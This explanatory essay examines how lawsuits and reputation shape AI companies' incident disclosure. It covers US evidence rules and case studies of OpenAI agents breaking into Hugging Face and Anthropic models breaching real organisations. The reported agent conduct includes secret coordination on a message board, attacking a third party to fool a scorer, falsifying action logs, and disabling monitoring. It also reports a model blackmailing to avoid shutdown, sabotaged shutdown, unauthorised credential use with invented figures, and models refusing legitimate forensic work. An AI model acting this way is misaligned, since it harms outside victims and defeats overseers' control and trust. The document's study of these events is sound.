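# How lawsuits and public reputation shape the way AI companies respond to incidents

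## What lawsuits and public opinion each punish after a failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Public databases have recorded more than 9,000 harmful incidents since 2016, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). They include a chatbot telling a student to die and search engine changes that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The company that built or ran the system usually knows the most about what went wrong, and it has to decide how much to disclose and to whom.

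Companies deciding how to respond to an incident fear both lawsuits and reputational penalties. In a lawsuit, a court may order the company to pay based on evidence the company itself supplied. A reputational penalty is the loss of customers, staff, investors or political goodwill that follows bad news. Carmakers, drug companies and firms that lost customer data to hackers faced the same choice before AI companies did, under much the same law.

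### Four responses and several audiences

A company can acknowledge an incident by confirming that it happened and that the company's product played a part. It can settle by paying injured people to end their claims, often through a confidential settlement, whose terms both sides promise not to reveal. It can conceal what it knows by staying silent, withholding documents or describing the event misleadingly. Or it can release a public analysis, in which the company or an outside investigator explains what failed, why, and what changed afterwards. Other companies can learn far more from a public analysis than from any of the other responses. A bare acknowledgement shows them only that the failure is possible, and a confidential settlement often shows them even less.

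After a failure, a company can respond differently to audiences such as the injured family, regulators, investors, reporters and a judge, because different rules govern what it owes each of them. It can tell the public it is heartbroken about a death and, in the same month, deny in a court filing that its product caused the death. It can pay one family without admitting fault and fight the next family's claim. It can also report an incident to a regulator without telling the public. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about an incident the company had not disclosed publicly, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission would not say when it received the report, so OpenAI may have sent it only after outsiders had exposed the incident.

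US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks and holds the companies liable for misstatements. To see what companies disclose under this duty, Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings that the companies involved made before and after. The test was generous, since a general sentence about the risks of a company's AI could count as disclosure, but in half the cases the company had never disclosed that kind of risk. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Companies owe the legal duty to people who buy and sell shares, so a harm to outsiders enters a filing only when it threatens to cost the company money.

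### How a US injury lawsuit uses a company's words

A person hurt by a product (the plaintiff) starts a lawsuit by filing a complaint that sets out their allegations, often knowing little about what happened inside the company. They can learn more in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. An AI company may have to produce test results, system logs, safety memos and the messages engineers sent each other during the incident. This applies even if the company stayed silent in public. If the case settles before discovery, most of these records stay in the company's files.

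The plaintiff then has to get those words in front of a jury. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what they assert is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Courts edition) do not treat a party admission, which is a company's own statement offered against it by its opponent, as hearsay. Rule 801(d)(2) includes anything an employee said about a matter within the scope of the job while still employed, even if management did not approve it. An engineer's remark about a filter that keeps failing can therefore qualify, just as the chief executive's letter to customers can.

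The company also cannot use the rule to introduce its own reassuring statements, although a plaintiff can use it to introduce the company's damaging ones. Rule 106 helps the company a little by letting it insist, when a plaintiff reads out part of a document, that the jury also hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it. This gives a careful public analysis some protection against selective quotation, but it does not keep out damaging passages that are quoted accurately.

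A company's internal safety review can be used as evidence against it. Pan Am Flight 812 flew into a mountainside in Bali on April 22, 1974, killing everyone aboard. Pan Am had spent months reviewing its own safety record and problems to make flying safer, and the resulting report was dated one day after the crash. In *In Re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, approved the victims' families' use of that report against the airline. It was a party admission because seven of the eight people who wrote it were experienced Pan Am crew members writing about matters within their jobs. The jury found that management had committed willful misconduct in entrusting the flight to its captain, and that finding lifted a treaty limit of $75,000 in damages per passenger. Jurors also had other evidence, including a government report, and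 nobody can tell how much weight they gave to Pan Am's own.

Such documents do the most damage as proof of prior knowledge. A plaintiff who alleges negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends heavily on what the company knew. Rule 404(b) permits using earlier wrongs to prove knowledge or the absence of mistake, though not to suggest that the defendant tends to commit such wrongs. If an AI company publishes an analysis after a first incident, a second person hurt in the same way can use it to show that the company knew of the danger by that date.

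A company that knew about a fault may also have to pay more in damages. Ordinary damages compensate the plaintiff for a loss. Courts can add punitive damages as punishment, but they generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as continuing to sell a product in conscious disregard of a known danger. This is the main legal reason why concealing a fault is risky. A company's records may help a plaintiff prove that a fault existed even if the company promptly fixed it, but if they show that the company found the fault and kept quiet, they also help prove conduct that a jury may want to punish.

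### What the law keeps out of court

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and client out of discovery if they were made for legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a failed safety test by emailing the result to its lawyers. Because privilege depends on confidentiality, a company that publishes a lawyer's findings gives up the privilege for what it publishes and may also lose it for related communications.

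Work-product protection is separate from privilege and covers most material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker than privilege in one respect, since an opponent can sometimes obtain factual material by showing that they substantially need it and have no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. It usually does not cover a report the company would have written anyway for engineering reasons. Privilege and work-product protection both give companies a reason to run investigations through lawyers and keep the results private. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that companies suppress forensic findings because they fear creating evidence of negligence, a practice best documented after data breaches.

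Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using subsequent remedial measures, the repairs or changes a defendant makes after an accident, to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from leaving a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. Courts read "measures" broadly. The treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* includes redesigned products, new warnings, changed company rules and the dismissal of employees. A developer that retrains a model or adds a warning after a user is harmed should usually have this protection against that user's claim.

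Despite the exclusion, a plaintiff may still use a repair to contradict a witness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Crushendo's *FRE 407*, a study aid, gives the example of a shop that lays non-slip mats after a customer falls. The customer cannot offer the mats as proof of negligence, but can bring them up if the manager testifies that mats would not have been feasible. Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a teaching note, describes a less obvious case in which defendants testified that door chains and peepholes would have given a false sense of security. The court let the plaintiff respond with evidence of the measures they took after the attack.

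Rule 407 is also limited to changes made after the event that injured the plaintiff, according to the committee notes to the 1997 amendment, reproduced in the *2010 US Code* (2010). This limit matters for a product that harms people one at a time over many months. If a chatbot maker tightens a safety filter in March, after one user is harmed, and another user is harmed in June, the rule applies to the March change in the first user's case but not in the second's.

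For a company considering a public analysis, the most important gap is that most courts protect fixing a problem but not investigating its cause. The court in *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* applied a Fifth Circuit precedent to that effect and held that Rule 407 did not bar most of a "Root Cause Investigation Report". In *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), a federal district judge in Hawaii admitted an internal investigation report on a line-of-duty death and excluded only its recommendations. The judge relied on a footnote in the Bali case, although the Ninth Circuit had expressly declined to decide the point in that footnote and had cited a contrary decision from Georgia.

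A minority of courts exclude evidence of investigations as well as repairs, reasoning that a company can't repair a problem it hasn't investigated, according to the law firm Heyl Royster. Massachusetts courts exclude the results of a defendant's investigation into the causes of an accident, according to the state's notes on evidence law. Elsewhere, Rule 407 makes it fairly safe for a company to publish what it changed, but plaintiffs can use its account of what failed and why, which is the part other developers most need.

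The protection can also be weaker when the law compels a company to cooperate with an inquiry, or when the company tells customers about a defect. In the Bali case, the Ninth Circuit admitted a government report from an inquiry that began five days after the crash, partly because the law required Pan Am to cooperate. The court reasoned that admitting the report did not penalise the airline for a voluntary effort, and so did not conflict with the purpose of Rule 407. Under Rule 407(b) of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer of a defect is admissible to prove the defect.

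California, home to several of the largest AI companies, has a narrower version of the remedial-measures rule. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes evidence of later repairs only when a plaintiff offers it to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". The leading case on that wording is the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. His experts blamed metal fatigue in an aluminum gear box, while the company said the box broke on impact. Three years after the accident, the company switched to malleable iron. The jury heard about the switch, and Ault won $700,000.

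The court upheld the verdict. Ault's claims included strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Because a plaintiff making that claim need not prove negligence or culpable conduct, the majority held that section 1151 did not apply. It also reasoned that a company making tens of thousands of vehicles would not leave a flaw in place merely to keep one piece of evidence from one jury, because it would face many more lawsuits and damage to its "public image". The court also allowed expert testimony about two similar gear-box failures, because other accidents can help prove a defect, its cause or the maker's knowledge.

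Justice Clark wrote in dissent that manufacturers change products for cost, efficiency and sales appeal as well as safety, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes every model year. A jury that hears about only one of them may treat it as an admission that the product was defective. Federal law now matches Clark's position, because a 1997 amendment extended Rule 407 to product defects. A developer sued over a defective product may therefore find that its later fix is admissible to prove the defect in a California state court but not in a federal court applying Rule 407. *Ault* matters to AI companies to the extent that courts treat their systems as products.

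The majority's reasoning about incentives is persuasive for repairs but much less so for explanations. A manufacturer gains from fixing a flaw in a mass-produced product whatever the evidence rules are, because an unfixed flaw keeps injuring people and generating claims. The manufacturer faces no such claims for leaving an explanation unpublished, so it can fix the gear box, or the AI model, without telling anyone why.

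Settlement negotiations have firmer protection. Rule 408 bars the use of offers to compromise a disputed claim, and of statements made while negotiating, to prove or disprove the claim or its amount. Courts may still admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased or that someone tried to obstruct a criminal investigation. Under the U.S. Courts text, courts may also admit what a company said while negotiating over a regulator's claim if prosecutors later bring a criminal case. Section 1152 of the California Evidence Code likewise protects offers and negotiation statements, and extends to payments made "from humanitarian motives". These rules only govern what can be used as evidence in court. To keep the terms from the public, the parties also need to agree to confidentiality in the settlement.

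Section 1160 of the California Evidence Code protects apologies less than its reputation suggests. A plaintiff in a civil case cannot use an expression of sympathy to an injured person or their family as an admission of liability, but can use a statement of fault, even one in the same sentence. Advocate Magazine's *Defense apologies at trial* describes the law's aim as encouraging people to say "sorry" without admitting wrongdoing. A company could safely write to a bereaved family that it grieves with them, but if it added that its safety filter had failed, a plaintiff could use that statement. The section also covers only messages "made to that person or to the family", so it may not cover a public blog post. Whether apologies reduce claims in practice is discussed with the other evidence on the risks of openness.

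### What reputation punishes

The most obvious reputational penalty is for the failure itself. Customers may leave a product that hurt somebody, and politicians may take an interest. Neither group needs the proof of fault that a court would require. A company that wins its lawsuit can still lose its customers, and newspapers may already have published evidence that a judge keeps from the jury.

Appearing to hide a failure brings a separate penalty, which can grow larger than the penalty for the failure itself. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*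 (2026) opened with that admission. The agents had not disturbed a busy community, since the site had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, but coverage soon turned to who had known about the posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had learned of the episode weeks earlier. Fortune noted that no US law had required disclosure, so this is a fairly clear case of a company's silence hurting its reputation without breaking US law.

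The pressure had an effect. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed the incident, and on September 16 it released one with six incident reports (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported in *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026) that OpenAI had tended to hold findings back until it could bundle several together or release them with a new model. It may now publish before it fully understands a behaviour, even if no one was harmed. In one of the six cases, a model that was asked for a county's revenue figures used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the data, and invented numbers. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were not a full list of known problems and that cases involving third parties may take longer to disclose. Those cases are also the most likely to lead to lawsuits, although OpenAI's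 stated reasons for the delay are security and the length of investigations.

Disclosing disturbing test results can also damage a company's reputation when its rivals stay quiet. In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a 120-page safety report on Claude Opus 4. In one fictional test scenario, the model often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described alarmed headlines and users who said the report made them distrust both the model and the company. Around the same time an outside group, Palisade Research, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests, so Anthropic's model was not the only one with disturbing results. People who read only the headlines about Claude could learn that Anthropic had published its tests, but little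 about whose model was safer.

Goldman feared that other companies would disclose less as a result, but the evidence for this is thin. Her examples of rivals falling short, a Google model report that came weeks late and an OpenAI model released without one, date from March and April 2025, before the backlash. OpenAI's framework of September 2026 is evidence against her prediction. Other sources share her concern that bad publicity discourages disclosure. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study focused on India, lists reputational damage and legal consequences among the reasons organisations do not report incidents. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that AI laboratories may keep some safety research internal to avoid bad publicity. Speaking up can also invite suspicion. When AI executives warned in September 2026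 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain.

### A simple decision rule

A small calculation shows how the two fears combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of cost, and it treats the choice as one between full disclosure and silence. Disclosure costs L_d + R_d, the legal cost plus the reputational cost. Silence costs nothing if the facts stay hidden. If they come out, the company pays L_h + R_h, which are higher because juries and the public punish hiding as well as the failure. With p as the chance that the facts come out anyway, the expected cost of silence is p(L_h + R_h). Disclosure is cheaper when

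p > (L_d + R_d) / (L_h + R_h).

Let L_d = 60, R_d = 20, L_h = 120 and R_h = 80. Disclosure costs 80 and silence costs 200 if the incident is exposed, so disclosure is cheaper only when p, the chance of exposure, exceeds 0.4. A company that puts that chance at 0.3 expects silence to cost 60, so it keeps quiet. Two separate changes would reverse that choice.

| Situation | Cost of disclosure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
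|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0.3 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | Silence |
| L_d cut to 25, p = 0.3 | 25 + 20 = 45 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | Disclosure |
| L_d = 60, p raised to 0.6 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 | Disclosure |

A reporting protection is a legal rule that limits how an incident report may be published or used against the company that filed it. It mainly lowers L_d, while outside researchers, whistleblowers, mandatory reports and discovery raise p. A kinder public response to companies that come forward would lower R_d. But in this example, even cutting R_d to zero would only make disclosure and silence equal at 60, because the legal cost of disclosure alone equals the expected cost of silence. Reputation could matter more with different invented numbers.

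Real companies have to guess at every term, and p is especially hard to estimate. Public incident databases contain only the cases that became public, so nobody can use them to count the ones that stayed hidden. Managers may also misjudge p in their own favour, for instance by overlooking an employee who might talk or a public edit history.

The formula has no term for what other companies would learn from a public analysis. At p = 0.3, the company saves an expected 20 units by staying silent. Suppose a public analysis would have let two competitors avoid the same failure, saving each competitor and its users a combined 100 units. Silence then leaves others 200 units worse off, but the company's expected saving is still 20 units.

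## How OpenAI's published findings on the Hugging Face break-in met a state lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within six weeks, both companies and outside researchers had published detailed accounts of the break-in. California sued OpenAI in November, and much of the state's complaint repeats facts that OpenAI had already released. The state's claims remain allegations, but the case is an early example of how a company's public analysis of an AI incident can become part of a lawsuit against it.

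### How OpenAI learned of its own break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and an internal research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the start of the main episode to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13.

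Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not yet know which model was responsible or whether the intruder had touched customer data.

OpenAI took another four days to connect the break-in to its own systems. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an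 OpenAI server.

OpenAI announced its role the next day and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally" (OpenAI, 2026). That is true of the July 19 alert, but a reader could easily miss that Hugging Face had caught the intruder first and that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to identify the target.

### What other developers could learn from each account

Hugging Face's first disclosure was short but useful to anyone defending a website. Its staff had used AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models they tried first refused because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model running on its own machines and advised other companies to have one ready before they need it.

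In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI identified the attacker and the setting and warned developers that a sandbox might not contain a capable model, but it left out most of what they would need to prevent a repeat. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who wanted the company to share far more "so we can learn from it". Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue also wanted the details released, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

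On July 28 Hugging Face published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quoted the timeline at length, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) called it a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". OpenAI contributed to the timeline and published its own update the same day, which Fortune (2026) noted had seven bullet points compared with Hugging Face's 23 pages. In it, OpenAI said that the research model was never meant for release and that agents had also used accounts on four other services. Security teams could check their own systems against Hugging Face's timeline, but AI developers still knew little about why OpenAI's controls had failed.

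OpenAI filled much of that gap on August 26 with its technical report, after previewing some of the findings at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. The most useful part for another developer, and probably the most damaging for OpenAI, is the record of missed warnings:

- On about May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
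- On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Another company could decide in advance which signals stop a test and who must be told about them.

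The report also traced the behaviour to the design of the test and to the models' training. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. In training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways its developers never intended, and this probing became more common as one training run went on. A developer could respond by removing broken tasks and checking which shortcuts its training rewards.

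In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's account, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents and did not answer Forlini's question about them.

### What the independent investigators found

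The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

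METR also corrected OpenAI on the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said the agents were after the test's solutions, and its August report still described them as looking for answers online. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of the board's creation. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool. The lesson for other developers is therefore different, because better security for the answer key would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

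The two August reports also seem to conflict about tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified parts of the record, all in small tests. The reports may refer to different logs, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Together, the reports give developers good reason to keep a second record that agents cannot access.

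OpenAI set limits on this investigation. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. The agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had investigated. OpenAI was fairly generous within those limits. It extended the visit from two days to six when METR found gaps in the data, and METR reported that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

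METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the researchers said they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and acknowledged that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but concern about how companies would react to reputational harm still influenced the independent account.

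### California's claims

State officials had started asking questions well before these reports appeared. On August 4, a group of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. Fifteen states joined the demand for records, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that OpenAI promised to give them its technical report and publish its findings. Alabama opened an investigation on August 21, which its attorney general's office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By early September California was investigating too, according to a POLITICO report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

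California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. California's law on reporting AI incidents did not cover the break-in, so the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much broader statutes. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke it by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and by assuring the public that its tests were secure and closely monitored. The second claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

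California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

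The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every person who received a misleading assurance, the total for a million people would be $5 billion. Even if the penalties were small, a court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could be expensive.

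Two of the allegations concern disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages allegedly described only selected incidents, and only in general terms.

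### Allegations that OpenAI had already published

Bonta cited OpenAI's October and November publications. Other allegations in the complaint's introduction have no citation but closely match facts that one of the companies or METR had already published.

| California's allegation | Where the same information appeared |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models with protections removed | OpenAI's July 21 announcement |
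| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack | OpenAI's technical report, August 26 |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's technical report, August 26 |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | An OpenAI report in October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | An OpenAI research report in November |
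| The attack lasted about two and a half days | Hugging Face's timeline, July 28 |
| Hundreds of agents took part | METR's report, August 26 |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI gave inadequate answers to subpoenas | The state's own dealings with OpenAI |

The technical report would probably count as a party admission, and OpenAI would struggle to dismiss it as one engineer's opinion because the company published it in its own name. The June 27 entry could be especially useful to the state because it shows that, two weeks before the attack, staff knew agents were misusing an internal service but let the test continue.

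Bonta may also be able to use the report's list of security improvements in court. He could argue, following *Ault*, that California's rule on later repairs does not cover his claims because they do not depend on negligence or culpable conduct. A court might disagree, particularly since the complaint accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly.

The state's version does not always match OpenAI's. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that it found the activity in its systems through its own alert, then contacted Hugging Face and established the link with its help. The difference is small, but it shows that publishing a full chronology gives a company a dated account to set against an opponent's summary.

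### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Its spokesperson cited the technical report, the independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework OpenAI created in September. The company also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and said it would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office.

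There is good evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and other labs disclosed break-ins of their own. Four days before California sued, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

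The wider pattern weakens any suggestion that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it does not rebut the allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards or withheld information from the state. California also had an ordinary reason to start with OpenAI, since hundreds of the company's agents had carried out an attack on a named victim.

### Did the state punish candour?

On one reading, California is punishing OpenAI for being open. If OpenAI had not published its October findings about disabled monitoring, they would not have appeared in a complaint the following month. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in August, when the attorneys general criticised OpenAI for running the test without its usual safeguards, a fact the company had volunteered on July 21. Lawyers at other AI companies may therefore advise their clients to publish less.

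The order of events suggests that OpenAI's published findings did not prompt the state to act. The 15 states demanded records three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Their letter drew on Hugging Face's report and press coverage (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), so OpenAI could not have avoided their attention by withholding its own analysis. Much of the suit also concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it promised beforehand. The state could have brought those claims even if OpenAI had disclosed everything perfectly afterwards.

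On the other reading, California is punishing OpenAI for publishing a great deal about one famous incident while withholding the wider record that the state had asked for. The limits on METR's work fit this reading, since they excluded the question of a wider pattern. The gap between OpenAI's public and private numbers fits it too. On July 28 OpenAI wrote of a "small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials, and its September disclosures covered only six incidents. It later gave the attorney general a figure above 80. These counts measure different things, because an agent can escape control without touching anyone else's account, and OpenAI may have found many of the incidents after July. But readers could not have worked out the larger number from the published reports.

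OpenAI's reports did, however, disclose its decision not to stop the June test and evidence that bad behaviour had increased during training, which a purely defensive account would have omitted. The company may also have had lawful grounds for withholding material from the state. Outside lawyers worked on the response with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, so OpenAI may be able to claim privilege or work-product protection for some of the investigation. Redactions may protect the organisations its agents broke into.

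The subpoenas and OpenAI's written responses would be the best evidence for choosing between these readings. If Bonta asked for a log of incidents and OpenAI had one but sent blog posts, the charge of selective candour would be strong. It would be much weaker if OpenAI had raised valid legal objections or was still handing over documents in stages. Internal messages could show when the company learned of the 80 incidents and why it published only some of them.

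California's treatment of other AI companies would also help show whether publishing less protects a company from lawsuits. Other companies would have good reason to conclude that silence is safer if the state left alone a company with a similar record that had published little, and to conclude the opposite if it spared one that had given investigators full access to its records. If the state can prove its case only with OpenAI's published reports, the trial would show that publishing them had weakened OpenAI's legal position.

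For now, selective candour better explains the state's complaints about disclosure, although the only detailed account of the subpoena dispute comes from the state. OpenAI's publications probably did not cause the lawsuit, but they made parts of it easier to write. That may be enough to deter other companies from publishing similar findings, because their lawyers have to consider how an opponent could use a document as well as why an opponent would sue.

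### How Hugging Face's early disclosure changed OpenAI's choice

By the time OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, it had little chance of keeping this secret. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and found an OpenAI server name in its evidence. In the decision rule described earlier, the chance of exposure, p, was close to 1. With the same invented figures and p at 0.95, the expected loss would be 190 units from silence and 80 from disclosure. OpenAI's admission on July 21 is therefore weak evidence of how open the company would have been with a freer choice.

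Hugging Face's response also made it less risky for OpenAI to admit its role. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also provided a friendly quotation for the announcement. If Hugging Face had sued, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a stronger reason to limit what OpenAI said.

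OpenAI's speed made its account less accurate. A day after making the connection, the company went public with an explanation of the agents' motive that METR later corrected. The attorneys general repeated OpenAI's explanation, that the agents had meant to steal an answer key, in their August 4 letter. An early account can still be useful if the company labels it as preliminary, as OpenAI did, and later corrects it.

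Hugging Face could force OpenAI to admit its role in the break-in, but it could not see the warnings OpenAI's staff had missed, or incidents that affected other organisations or nobody at all. OpenAI had much more freedom over what to publish about those. It disclosed the missed warnings voluntarily, though under heavy public pressure. It stayed silent about the German wiki episode until outside researchers exposed it. The wiki posts did far less damage than the break-in, which may partly explain the silence, but there was also no victim with security staff reconstructing what had happened.

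## How Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It found three by the next day and published an account within a week. The victims it could reach had not noticed an intruder. OpenAI came forward when exposure was almost certain, so Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of what a company reveals when no victim is pressing it.

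### Four break-ins in old test records

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on July 30, 2026. Staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same company. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet. In the most damaging case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

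The earliest of these events happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three organisations on July 27, but had not yet reached the third when it published.

On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The case was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had designed its July search for speed, and the search missed the set of records that contained this case. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that had also investigated OpenAI. They then screened about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

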